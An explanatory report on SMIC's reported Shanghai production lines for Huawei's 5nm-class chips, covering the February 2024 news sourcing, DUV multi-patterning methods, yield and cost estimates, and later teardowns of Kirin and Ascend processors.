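# SMIC's Shanghai production lines for Huawei's 5nm-class chips

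## What was reported in early 2024, and on what authority?

In early February 2024, *China on cusp of next-generation chip production despite US curbs* (Financial Times, 2024) reported that Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, had assembled new production lines in Shanghai to mass-produce chips for Huawei, the Chinese phone and telecoms company. The chips would be 5-nanometre (5nm), one generation behind the 3nm chips that then led the industry. SMIC intended to make them with American and Dutch machines it already had. The US government had been trying for years to keep both companies from reaching this level of chip technology.

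The story relied on unnamed sources. Two people "familiar with the move" told the paper about the lines. Two people with knowledge of the plans, quite possibly the same two, said the lines were for 5nm Kirin processors, the main chips in Huawei's premium phones, and that the companies hoped to start making them as early as 2024. If the phone chips went well, SMIC would also make the Ascend 920, Huawei's most powerful processor for artificial intelligence (AI), at 5nm. The sources described only the assembly of the lines as done.

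Most accounts date the story to Tuesday 6 February. Stratfor's *China* (2024) has it a day earlier, perhaps only because of time zones.

### How Huawei came to need SMIC

SMIC is a Shanghai-based foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. China brought in 90.8% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which reached a record $3.19 billion, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. The designs in this case come from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm. HiSilicon is "fabless", the term used in Yole Group's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, which means that it designs the Kirin and Ascend processors but relies on other companies to make them.

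Until 2020, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry, made chips for Huawei. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to Huawei by chipmakers anywhere in the world that use American technology. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, its second-largest customer, the same month, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). TSMC's president confirmed in October that shipments had ended on 15 September (Caixin, 2020).

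TSMC was already making a 5nm chip for Huawei in 2020. It made the Kirin 9000 phone processor on its N5 process, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials*. If the 2024 plan worked, it would return Huawei roughly to its 2020 position, but with the factory in Shanghai.

In August 2023, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone without advance notice, while the US commerce secretary was visiting China. Its processor was a new Kirin, the 9000S. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart and measures them, concluded from features on the die (the chip's rectangle of silicon) that SMIC had made the chip. The die measured 107 square millimetres, 2% more than that of the TSMC-made Kirin 9000. Its features were finer than those of SMIC's 14nm process and coarser than those of 5nm chips, and the spacing of its gates, fins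 and lower wiring pointed to 7nm. SMIC calls this second-generation 7nm process N+2.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, pointed out that American export controls had aimed to limit both companies to chips no more advanced than 10nm. The Kirin 9000S was therefore a breakthrough, even though it was well behind the best chips in the world. The chip also made the February 2024 story easier to believe, because SMIC had surprised nearly everyone with it six months earlier.

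### What "5nm" means

The names of chip generations, or nodes, began as measurements, though nothing in a 5nm chip measures five nanometres. The journalist Samuel K. Moore explained in *The Node Is Nonsense* that the names once referred to the length of a transistor's gate, the part that controls the current. For a long time, that length was about half the distance from one wire to the next. Each generation shrank these features by 30%, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many fitted on the same piece of silicon.

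The two lengths drifted apart in the mid-1990s, but the industry kept giving each new generation a smaller number. By the 7nm generation the gates were about 15nm long, according to IEEE Spectrum. On the industry roadmap that Moore cites, a 5nm chip has a distance of 48nm from one gate to the next (the contacted gate pitch) and 36nm from one wire to the next (the metal pitch). The product of the two, 1,728 square nanometres, is a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor can occupy.

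SMIC could call the process on its Shanghai lines 5nm without matching those dimensions. The only way to check is to measure a chip, as TechInsights did with the Kirin 9000S. The Financial Times's sources gave no dimensions.

SMIC's machines print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at a wavelength of 193nm, which is too coarse to form the finest layers of a 5nm-class chip in one exposure, so the factory needs several passes for those layers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines avoid much of that work by using light with a wavelength of 13.5nm, roughly 14 times shorter according to IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it cannot sell them to China.

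### The figures and who vouched for them

The Financial Times attributed its claims to several groups of people and gave no source for one of the most quoted. People usually retell the story as one claim from one set of insiders.

| Claim | Source in the article |
|---|---|
| SMIC has put together new lines in Shanghai for Huawei's chips | Two people familiar with the move |
| SMIC aims to make 5nm chips with its existing US and Dutch tools | Two people with knowledge of the plans |
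| The Ascend 920 will follow at 5nm if the phone chips succeed | "The two people" |
| SMIC has increased its 7nm capacity for Kirin and AI chips | Two people familiar with the matter |
| SMIC charges 40–50% more than TSMC at 5nm and 7nm | Three people close to Chinese chip companies |
| SMIC's yield is less than one-third of TSMC's | None given, and no node given |
| Tighter export controls make expansion harder | One person close to SMIC |

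The price comparison covers both nodes, but SMIC had no 5nm chip on the market in February 2024, so the 5nm price can only have been a quotation or an estimate. For 7nm, the three people could have known what SMIC was charging. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* describes them as connected to chip designers, who would be paying SMIC. That is plausible, but the original wording was only "Chinese chip companies".

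Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. The paper's sentence about it follows the one on 5nm and 7nm prices and mentions neither node. Tom's Hardware and Asia Times both gave the figure as SMIC's 7nm yield, and Asia Times also credited it to "some experts". Van Gerven's *China gears up for 5nm production* and Asia Financial's *Huawei, SMIC Set to Defy US Sanctions With 5nm Chips* left the node out, as the original does. 7nm is the sensible reading because it was the only one of the two nodes with SMIC chips on sale. That is still an inference, and the wording does not justify quoting the figure as a 5nm yield. The paper also did not state TSMC's yield, so "less than one-third" cannot be converted into a percentage.

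The article gave no 5nm yield, no name for the plant and no count of wafers per month, the usual measure of a line's capacity. The missing wafer count is the worst of these gaps, because "production lines" could mean anything from a pilot set-up to a plant able to supply millions of phones. The article also didn't specify the kind of lithography, but we can infer by elimination that the lines use DUV, because EUV sales to China are banned.

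The report was more specific about the tools, saying that the 7nm and 5nm lines contained American machines that SMIC had stockpiled before the restrictions, along with ASML machines shipped in 2023. A month later, *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor in Huawei's new premium smartphone* (Koc and Hawkins, 2024) reported something similar about the Kirin 9000S. Its sources, also anonymous, said that SMIC had made the chip with equipment from the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research, and some said that SMIC had obtained the machines before the US ban of October 2022. This supports the stockpiling claim but is not evidence either way on whether the same machines could make 5nm chips.

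### What Reuters relayed and what it found out

Reuters is often wrongly credited with the 5nm story. On 6 February it ran a short summary, which GDN Online carried, attributing the lines, the tools and the 5nm aim to the Financial Times. Reuters added only that Huawei and SMIC had not immediately replied to its questions. Huawei had declined to comment to the Financial Times, and SMIC had not answered. The summary left out the prices and the yield. TechPowerUp nevertheless wrote of a "fresh Reuters report" and of Reuters' industry sources, and added an $8.8 billion Shanghai plant that appears in neither the original article nor the summary. A reader who saw both versions could easily have counted two independent reports.

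Reuters had published its own story the day before, but it did not concern 5nm chips. Three people told Reuters that Huawei relied on a single facility for both its Ascend and its Kirin chips, and two of them said that a low yield was limiting output. Huawei had put the AI chips first and slowed production of the Mate 60, according to iTnews Asia's *AI chip demand forces Huawei to slow smartphone production*. The story separately supports the idea that SMIC had a yield problem with the chips it was already making, and it explains why Huawei would want more production lines of any kind. Later in February, Reuters also reported, in a story carried by The Japan Times (2024), that Washington had cut off more American supplies to SMIC's most advanced plant, known as SMIC South.

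### How people took it at the time

Douglas Fuller, an expert on China's chip industry, was the only outside commentator quoted in the Financial Times article. He asked whether this might be "just a demonstration by Huawei and SMIC" to show the Chinese government that it could be done. "If money is no object, then it might happen," he said.

A more suspicious report on the trade site Telecoms.com, *Huawei reportedly set to produce 5nm smartphone chips* (2024), said the most likely sources were people who wanted Chinese chipmaking to look as good as possible. It expected more anonymous briefings of the same kind, but allowed that the claims might still be accurate. It also noted that a new node normally takes about two years, and SMIC seemed to be attempting it in one.

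The article reported high prices and a poor yield, which no publicist for SMIC would have volunteered, so it looks less like a planted story. But these figures don't make the two sources for the 5nm plan any more reliable. The prices came from three people close to chip companies, and the paper did not say they were the same people who had described the new lines. Recent events also gave reason for caution. In December 2023 a new Huawei laptop set off talk of another Chinese breakthrough, but in early January TechInsights traced its processor to stock that TSMC had delivered before the September 2020 cut-off, according to Asia Times.

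There was less argument than one might expect about whether SMIC could physically make 5nm-class chips. Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice-president who first proposed the immersion lithography used in ASML's DUV machines, said in October 2023 that SMIC should be able to reach 5nm with ASML machines it was already running. His interview appeared in the South China Morning Post's *Huawei, SMIC chip advances cannot be stopped by ‘futile’ US sanctions*. In December, an unnamed industry source told the South Korean site The Elec that SMIC was preparing a 5nm process on DUV, so the February story was not the first report of SMIC's 5nm plans.

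Chip engineers told Asia Times that DUV could produce 5nm chips, but at up to several times the cost of making them with EUV. Commentators in the same article thought the project was more political than commercial. The article put SMIC's likely yields at 50% for 7nm and 30–40% for 5nm. These figures have since been widely repeated, but they deserve little weight because the article attributes the 5nm range to a writer at the technology site Wccftech, and SMIC had never disclosed a yield for either node.

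In late January, Peter Wennink, then the chief executive of ASML, told Bloomberg that SMIC would never produce advanced chips in commercially meaningful numbers without EUV. Koc and Hawkins quoted him as saying, "The yield is going to kill you." Commerce Department officials were still saying that they had seen no evidence that SMIC was making even 7nm chips "at scale".

Lin and Wennink disagreed less than it seems, because Lin was mostly addressing whether SMIC could make such a chip, and Wennink whether it could make enough of them to run a business. Fuller pointed out that a state that wants the chips badly enough can pay for a process no ordinary company would choose.

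Within a week, the title of one briefing, *China’s 5nm chip capability deepens Western concern* (2024), presented the plan as an existing capability, although the briefing's own analysis was that SMIC still had to improve its yield and cut its costs before it could serve Chinese consumers. At that point the only evidence of a 5nm capability was what a few anonymous people had told one newspaper. TechInsights did not find a more advanced SMIC process in a Huawei phone until December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025).

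## How can such chips be made without EUV, and at what yield and cost?

How fine a pattern an optical machine can print depends on its light and its lens. Engineers write the limit as

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, or roughly the width of one line. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. SMIC's best DUV machines are immersion scanners, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to widen that cone. Asia Times reports that some analysts think SMIC made the Kirin 9000S on ASML's NXT:2000i. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* gives the machine's numerical aperture as 1.35, the highest in the industry. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the mask and the light-sensitive coating. It can't fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, and 0.28 is a realistic value for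 a factory.

That gives 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 40nm, so one exposure can print lines with a pitch of about 80nm. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* lists a slightly better resolution of 38nm for another immersion model, or a pitch of 76nm. The industry roadmap for 5nm has a wire pitch of 36nm, less than half of either figure. An EUV machine has a much smaller aperture, 0.33, but its wavelength is so short that even an undemanding k1 of 0.4 gives a pitch of about 33nm in one exposure.

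### Dividing the pitch

A factory with only DUV can print a coarse pattern and then divide it into a finer one. The obvious way is to split the lines between two masks, print and etch half of them, and then print the other half in between. However, the two halves can be misaligned. ASML quotes an error of 2.5nm between layers printed on different 1980Fi machines. If the gaps should be 20nm wide, an error that size makes one gap 17.5nm and its neighbour 22.5nm.

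Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) gets all the lines from a single exposure:

1. The scanner prints lines 80nm apart, and the factory etches them into a temporary layer. Engineers call these temporary lines mandrels.
2. A deposition tool coats everything with a thin, even film.
3. A plasma etch strips the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sides of each mandrel.
4. Another etch removes the mandrels. Two strips of film, known as spacers, remain for every mandrel, so the pitch is now 40nm.
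5. The factory uses the spacers as a stencil to etch the layer below.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) turns the 40nm pattern into a new set of mandrels and repeats the cycle, reducing the pitch to about 20nm. Semiconductor Digest described one version that took one exposure, two film depositions, two wet etches and four plasma etches.

Self-alignment doesn't remove every placement error. Suppose the mandrels are 20nm wide and spaced 80nm center to center, with 20nm of film on each side. Once the mandrels are removed, all the gaps are 20nm. If the mandrels are 1nm too wide, the gaps alternate between 21nm and 19nm across the whole wafer, although nothing was misaligned. Engineers call this pitch walk, and it can arise in either of SAQP's two rounds.

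*Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes a trial of the method on fins, the thin upright walls of silicon that carry a transistor's current. The researchers printed a 90nm pitch and divided it by four. The resulting fins were 7nm wide at the top, with an average pitch walk of only 0.5nm. Edge roughness was a bigger problem. SAQP left the lines slightly wavy, with a roughness of about 2.2nm, while Semiconductor Digest gives a target of under 1nm for such fins.

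Wiring needs even more masks because spacers form long parallel lines and closed loops, while a circuit needs short wires that stop in the right places. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, the lithography specialist chentfred counted one mask for the original pattern and up to four more to cut or block parts of it. The factory has to align each cut with lines already on the wafer, which reintroduces alignment error.

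SMIC is evidently trying to limit the number of masks. In a patent application first filed in October 2024, it proposed using SAQP for the densest zones of a layer and two ordinary exposures for the looser zones, with some masks used for both. By chentfred's count, the whole layer would need only five masks. The application mentions a minimum pitch of 24nm, but companies patent many things they never put into production.

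TSMC's 5nm process gives a rough idea of how many extra masks are needed without EUV. WikiChip estimates that the process needs about 81 masks with EUV and would have needed about 115 without it, because 11 to 13 EUV masks replace around 35 immersion layers. As an illustration, if each of the 34 extra masks ruined 1% of the dies, about 29% of the dies would be lost (1 − 0.99³⁴).

### What SMIC did in N+3

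Measurements of a SMIC chip show where the company used these methods. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut through a Kirin 9030, the Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes on N+3, its third-generation 7nm-class process. They compared it with a MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a late 7nm-class process that uses some EUV. M0 is the lowest layer of wiring, just above the transistors, and M1 and M2 are the next two.

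| Feature | Pitch in N+3 | Method the pitch points to | Pitch in N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | about 32nm | SAQP, from a 128nm pattern | 34nm |
| M0 | 32.5nm | SAQP | about 40nm |
| M1 | 38nm | SADP | 57nm |
| M2 | 40nm | SADP | about 40nm |

The pitches are consistent with the resolution formula. The lines in the higher layers, M4 to M6, have a pitch of 80–82nm, which is right at the limit of a single exposure. For M1, SMIC has to print lines at a 76nm pitch and halve it with SADP. Since 76nm is exactly the limit that follows from ASML's quoted resolution, SADP can make M1's pitch almost no smaller.

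M0 is too fine for SADP, so SMIC needed a second round of spacers. DUV can easily print the initial pattern, whose 130nm pitch is four times M0's 32.5nm. The difficulty lies in the steps after exposure. In the cross-sections, the M0 trenches narrow towards the bottom visibly more than those of M1 and M2. Some narrowing is deliberate, because it helps copper fill the trench without gaps, but Ahmad and Wagner attribute its extent to the tight pitch and the deeper, narrower trenches.

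The 128nm fin pattern is inferred from a single grid that fits the fins in both a processor core and a block of memory. Cross-sections like these can distinguish double from quadruple patterning, but they can't show what wavelength of light made the pattern. The conclusion that SMIC worked without EUV therefore still rests partly on the sales ban. It is a strong inference, since a company with EUV would have little reason to use SAQP for a 32.5nm layer.

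SMIC also saved space in the layout of its standard cells, the small blocks of transistors from which designers build a chip:

- Each transistor has two fins, where early fin-based processes had three or four, which makes the cell shorter but gives the transistor less current.
- The electrical contact to the gate sits directly above the working part of the transistor instead of off to one side.
- A single diffusion break, an isolating gap one gate pitch wide, separates neighbouring cells where older designs used two.

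N6 has the two-fin transistors and the single breaks but not the contacts over the active area. Compared with N+2, cell height fell from 252nm to 228nm and gate pitch from about 63nm to 57nm, so the same cell is about 18% smaller. The gate pitch is still well above the 48nm on the industry's 5nm roadmap, though the M0 wire pitch is tighter than the roadmap's 36nm.

Ahmad and Wagner think a successor to N+3 made with DUV could match the density of TSMC's 5nm process if it had a gate pitch of 54nm and cells 198nm high. The M2 pitch would have to shrink to about 35nm, and the M1 pitch to 36nm if SMIC kept its present ratio of wires to gates. Both layers would probably need self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP). Ahmad and Wagner consider each step plausible by itself but expect the combination to be harder and take longer than the move from N+2 to N+3.

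### What a yield figure means

A die fails if a serious defect lands on it, so big dies fail more often than small ones. The simplest model assumes that defects fall at random:

yield = exp(−die area × defect density)

The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 square millimetres, and roughly 449 dies of that size fit on a 300mm wafer. The table below compares a phone chip with a 600-square-millimetre AI chip, of which about 90 fit on a wafer. It illustrates the calculation and is not an estimate of SMIC's yield.

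| Phone-chip yield | Defects per cm² | Good phone chips per wafer | AI-chip yield | Good AI chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.86 | 135 | 0.6% | about one from every two wafers |
| 70% | 0.25 | 314 | 22% | about 20 |

A process that is merely bad for phones is hopeless for large AI chips. This explains why SMIC planned to start with phone chips.

The model underestimates yields for large dies, because real defects tend to cluster and designers of AI chips can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest. In mid-2025, LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* quoted Sam Wang, a consultant who had calculated yields for three Huawei chips, from a phone processor to a large AI accelerator. His estimates ranged from 46% down to 25% on a 7nm-class process and from 36% down to 15% on a 5nm-class one. If defects were random, a process that yielded 46% at 140 square millimetres would yield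 less than 4% at 600, so Wang's assumptions must have been much more favourable to large chips.

A yield means little without the size of the chip. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC's yield on Huawei's Ascend 910B to reach 30% by the end of 2025, according to Zafar in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The bank counted 78 of these dies on a wafer, which implies an area of around 680 square millimetres each. For a phone chip of 140 square millimetres, the same formula would give a yield of about 78%. The 910B is a 7nm chip, so these figures aren't evidence about N+3.

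### Testing the cost figures

Before SMIC had shipped any 5nm chips, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) estimated the extra cost of making them without EUV in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*. They expected lithography to cost 55–60% more. Since lithography is about 30% of the cost of processing a 5nm wafer, the whole process would cost 17–18% more, which they rounded to 20%. This estimate excludes the cost of chips lost to lower yield.

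That is compatible with the engineers' "several times" in Asia Times if yield accounts for most of the difference. By the Financial Times's figures, an SMIC wafer costs 1.4 to 1.5 times as much as one from TSMC and gives a third as many working chips, so each working chip costs 4.2 to 4.5 times as much. A processor that cost, say, $40 from TSMC would cost $168 to $180 from SMIC. Huawei could perhaps absorb that in an expensive phone, but not in a cheap one.

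The multiple of four holds only if the quoted price is for a wafer and the customer pays for the failed chips. The newspaper wrote that SMIC charged more for "products", which could equally mean finished chips. In that case Huawei would pay 1.4 to 1.5 times TSMC's price for each chip, and SMIC, or the state behind it, would bear the loss on the failed ones. The multiple of four is an upper-end scenario that nobody has reported as fact.

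### Where the later yield figures came from

For 7nm, at least, people who follow the supply chain have estimated the yield. In September 2023, Patel and colleagues reported hearing from China that N+2, SMIC's 7nm process, had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, twice TSMC's level on more advanced nodes. That would mean a yield of about 86% for a chip the size of the Kirin 9000S. Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, later estimated that the yield was under 40% in the second half of 2023, which implies at least six times as many defects.

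Part of the gap could come from chips that work but are too slow or use too much power, though Patel and colleagues said they didn't know how many there were. The lower figure is still more believable because it fits Reuters' reporting from early 2024, which included analysts' estimate of under 50%. By mid-2025, Sankar put 7nm yield at 60–70%, according to LaPedus. That is a normal improvement for a process two years into production.

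The 5nm yield figures are much less reliable. A Wccftech writer put the yield at 30–40% in February 2024, and a figure of 33% appeared in March 2025, after an account on X posted data from Kiwoom Securities, a South Korean broker. Citing that data, Wccftech reported that SMIC's 5nm yield was one-third of TSMC's, then later in the same article gave it as "33 percent". The two claims match only if TSMC's yield is 100%. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) repeated the one-third ratio two days later.

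A Korean article, translated in SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, shows the conversion from a ratio to a percentage more carefully. Kiwoom's analyst expected a yield of less than one-third of TSMC's and a price 50% higher. The article put TSMC's 5nm yield at over 90%, which gave around 30% for SMIC. The Financial Times had reported a yield under one-third of TSMC's and a price up to 50% higher 13 months earlier, and TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly to Manufacture 5nm Chips for Huawei Without EUV Machinery* (2024) repeated both figures in between. Kiwoom may have had its own information, but more likely the 30% estimate for 5nm came from that earlier ratio, which was unsourced and probably described 7nm. The post on X also linked the 5nm process to Huawei's Ascend 910C, which SMIC makes at 7nm.

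In May 2025, *Huawei's newest Kirin X90 chip allegedly manufactured on new SMIC 5 nm* (Ganti, 2025) reported a yield of 20%, citing an unnamed analyst. PhoneArena's *China's SMIC may have used older lithography gear* gave the same figure, relying largely on posts on X. Both articles were about the Kirin X90, a laptop processor that TechInsights soon found to be a 7nm chip, but the 20% could still describe test production. Sankar said at about that time that SMIC's "5.5nm" process was on a pilot line with a yield below 20%, and the two estimates may have a common source.

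Then a tipster on Weibo, the Chinese social network, put the 5nm yield at 60–70%. Sohail reported in *SMIC’s Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range* that the X account behind the Kiwoom post had asked a source in China, who said the tipster had made the figure up. Sankar gave the same range for 7nm, so someone may have attached a genuine estimate to the wrong process. Sankar's 5nm figure of under 20% is the best of these estimates, because he gave it under his own name and specified both the process and its stage of development. But it describes a pilot line in mid-2025, before SMIC had a product to sell.

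N+3 has been in a phone since late 2025, but assessments of its yield so far are qualitative. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights expected "significant yield challenges" because of the tight metal pitch, as Tom's Hardware reported. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) accepted in March that the Kirin 9030 was a production-quality phone chip, but predicted low yields on the much larger dies of data-centre AI chips. It gave no percentage for either. TechInsights has since reconstructed the full set of N+3 masks, according to its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. A mask count helps to estimate the cost of processing a wafer, but not how many of the chips on it work, a number that SMIC and Huawei know but don't publish.

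## Which chips have appeared since, and how many can SMIC make?

Between late 2023 and mid-2025, commentators said three times that SMIC had made a 5nm chip for a new device. Each time, TechInsights opened the device and found that the chip was not a 5nm chip made by SMIC.

The earliest case was the Kirin 9006C, the processor in the Qingyun L540 laptop that set off talk of a breakthrough in December 2023. It was a 5nm chip, as Huawei's website said, but TSMC made it, not SMIC as Tom's Hardware's *China poised to break 5nm barrier* presumed. According to TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop*, the chip has the same process and wiring layers as the TSMC-made Kirin 9000. Its package dates from week 35 of 2020, a few weeks before TSMC's shipments to Huawei ended. SMIC's shares fell 2% in Hong Kong, according to AJOT's *Huawei teardown shows 5nm chip made in Taiwan, not China*.

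The Mate 70 phone of late 2024 was a better test, because the Financial Times's sources had hoped for 5nm Kirin chips that year. The new chip was rumoured to be called the Kirin 9100. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 70 Pro+* instead identified a Kirin 9020 with a revised layout, made on N+2, the same process as the previous chip. That left Huawei about five years behind TSMC, according to The Star's *Huawei’s new Mate 70 phone shows its chip advances are stalling* (2024).

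In May 2025 the rumours moved to the Kirin X90, the processor in Huawei's MateBook Fold laptop. In June, TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) confirmed that this too was an N+2 chip. TechInsights added that SMIC probably had no 5nm equivalent it could produce at scale. That inference is weaker than the identification, because Huawei's choice of chip for one laptop doesn't show what else SMIC could make, but it fits the analyst Krish Sankar's account of a pilot line. SMIC must have been close to volume production of something better, because a phone with a more advanced chip went on sale five months later.

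### The Kirin 9030, the first N+3 chip

Huawei launched the Mate 80 phones in November 2025. The following month, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the Kirin 9030 in the Mate 80 Pro Max as an N+3 chip, based on its structure and dimensions. Bloomberg Government reported that TechInsights said the chip showed China's most advanced domestic chipmaking to date.

In June, TechInsights had used "5nm" and "N+3" as two names for the same process, which may be one reason the press still does. After measuring an N+3 chip, it described the process as an evolution of SMIC's 7nm-class technology and "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Only subscribers can see its detailed density comparison.

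Ahmad and Wagner published density figures from their own teardown in June 2026. They used a standard measure of how tightly a process can pack logic. It is a weighted average of the densities of two common circuit cells, with 60% of the weight on a simple logic gate and 40% on a flip-flop, which stores one bit. The figures are not a count of the transistors on the Kirin 9030.

For the processes below, the result depends only on the gate pitch and the cell height. The N+2 density is scaled proportionally from the N+3 figure, and the last row is Ahmad and Wagner's hypothetical successor to N+3.

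| Process | Gate pitch | Cell height | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 63nm | 252nm | about 93 |
| TSMC N6 | 57nm | 240nm | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57nm | 228nm | 113.4 |
| Possible SMIC successor | 54nm | 198nm | 137.8 |

N+3 is about 22% denser than N+2 ((252 ÷ 228) × (63 ÷ 57) ≈ 1.22) and 5% denser than TSMC's N6. The possible successor would match TSMC's N5, which puts N5 at about 138 million transistors per square millimetre. N+3 is 18% below that, so SMIC would need another 22% gain to catch up, the same as its gain from N+2 to N+3. By this measure, N+3 is almost exactly halfway between SMIC's old 7nm process and TSMC's 5nm.

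The finished chip supports this. The Kirin 9030's medium-sized processor cores have nearly the same design as the 9020's, but each takes up about 22% less area. The smaller cells account for 18%, and Ahmad and Wagner think layout improvements probably explain the rest.

Both teardowns place N+3 short of 5nm on logic density. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its smallest memory cell has an area of 0.0260 square micrometres, close to the cells in both Samsung's 7nm and 5nm generations. Samsung's memory cells shrank little between the two, so this similarity is only weak evidence that N+3 is a 5nm process.

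The Kirin 9030 is further behind in speed and power use than in density. The main core of Apple's M1, a chip from 2020, is 57% faster on integer calculations than Huawei's fastest core, at a similar 4.5 watts. One of Apple's low-power cores is 20% faster than the same Huawei core while drawing 1 watt, so it does about 5.4 times as much work per watt.

Some of that is due to Huawei's core designs, which are a few generations old. But SMIC's process also limits the designers. Ahmad and Wagner found only one type of logic cell in the Kirin 9030, with two fins per transistor. TSMC's customers on N6 can also use faster three-fin cells in the parts of a chip where speed matters most.

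### The Kirin 9050 Pro and stacking

Huawei's next flagship processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, achieves higher density in a different way, by stacking one die on top of another. Huawei calls this design LogicFolding. The chip appeared in September 2026 in the Mate XT 2, a tri-fold phone, and on 1 October in the Mate 90 Pro Max, according to *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026).

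The video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut open the Kirin 9050 Pro. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, reports that the computing die is made on N+3 and the second die, which holds cache memory and input-output circuits, on N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the same two processes but attributes them to a social media user who had studied photographs of the dies. The identification is plausible but less certain than that of the Kirin 9030, whose dimensions have been published.

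Copper contacts join the wiring of the two dies directly. In the fastest core, most of the circuits that do the calculations are on the upper die, and their cache is on the lower one. A signal can travel a short distance down instead of a long distance across, which saves time and power. But around 80,000 vertical connections run through the lower die and take up about 8% of its usable area.

According to *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026), Huawei claims a 55% increase in density on the same process node. He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, puts the density at about 155 million transistors per square millimetre for the Kirin 9030 Pro and 238 million for the 9050 Pro. Chu also gives 238 million but calls it a 28% gain, which doesn't fit He Tingbo's figures.

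Huawei's 238 million isn't directly comparable with the figure for TSMC's N5, though it is far higher. He's 155 million for the older, single-layer 9030 Pro is already well above the 113.4 million that Ahmad and Wagner calculated for N+3, so Huawei must be counting differently. Ahmad and Wagner explain that Huawei divides by the area the package covers, so a second layer raises the figure even if no transistor gets smaller. Split between two dies, 238 million is 119 million per layer, less than Huawei's figure for the 9030 Pro. By Huawei's method, a stacked AI chip from the American company AMD would reach about 460 million.

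So the Kirin 9050 Pro is not evidence of a 5nm process, though it may well be a much better phone chip. Huawei says it matches its predecessor's performance with 41% less power in the fastest processor cores and 58% less in the graphics unit. According to IT之家, the research firm Bernstein thinks the chip cuts Apple's lead in mobile chips from about four years to three.

Each die in the 9050 Pro's stack measures about 121 square millimetres, so the chip takes 72% more silicon than a 9030, but only half of that silicon has to come from the newer process. IT之家 suggests that the smaller dies should have a better yield than the 9030 Pro, though the yield of the finished stack may still be low. Huawei has kept the 9050 Pro for its most expensive models. The basic Mate 90, which costs 5,999 yuan, uses the Kirin 9030.

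### The Ascend processors

The 5nm Ascend 920 that the Financial Times's sources described has not appeared under that name. In April 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed rumours that SMIC would start mass-producing the 920 on N+3 in the second half of the year. It also cited a comparison of N+3's density to that of TSMC's 6nm process, which proved roughly accurate.

That September, Huawei published a plan for its AI chips up to 2028, which listed the Ascend 950PR, 950DT, 960 and 970 (Caixin Global, *Huawei unveils three-year AI chip roadmap as Nvidia faces setbacks in China*, 2025). The list doesn't include the 920, which Huawei may have renamed or dropped.

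The Ascend chips that shipped in 2025 were 7nm-class. Analysts believe SMIC makes the main die of the Ascend 910B on N+1, its first 7nm-class process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*. The Ascend 910C, which went into mass production in early 2025, joins two 910B chips in one package, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025).

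SMIC did not make all of those dies. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's, according to the research institute Epoch AI. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) also counts stockpiled dies as part of Huawei's supply, and identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, as the bottleneck. Ascend sales are a poor guide to SMIC's output because they include chips made by TSMC, and because a memory shortage can limit them even when SMIC has processors to spare.

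The Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC, and Huawei seems to have given it smaller dies for that reason. Epoch AI reports that it has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, where the 910C has two of about 665, and thinks the likely reason is yield. At a defect density that lets 70% of phone chips work, the random-defect formula predicts that a wafer would give about 15 good dies of the larger size or 52 of the smaller. Each processor needs two dies, so a wafer would supply about 7 processors with the larger dies or 26 with the smaller.

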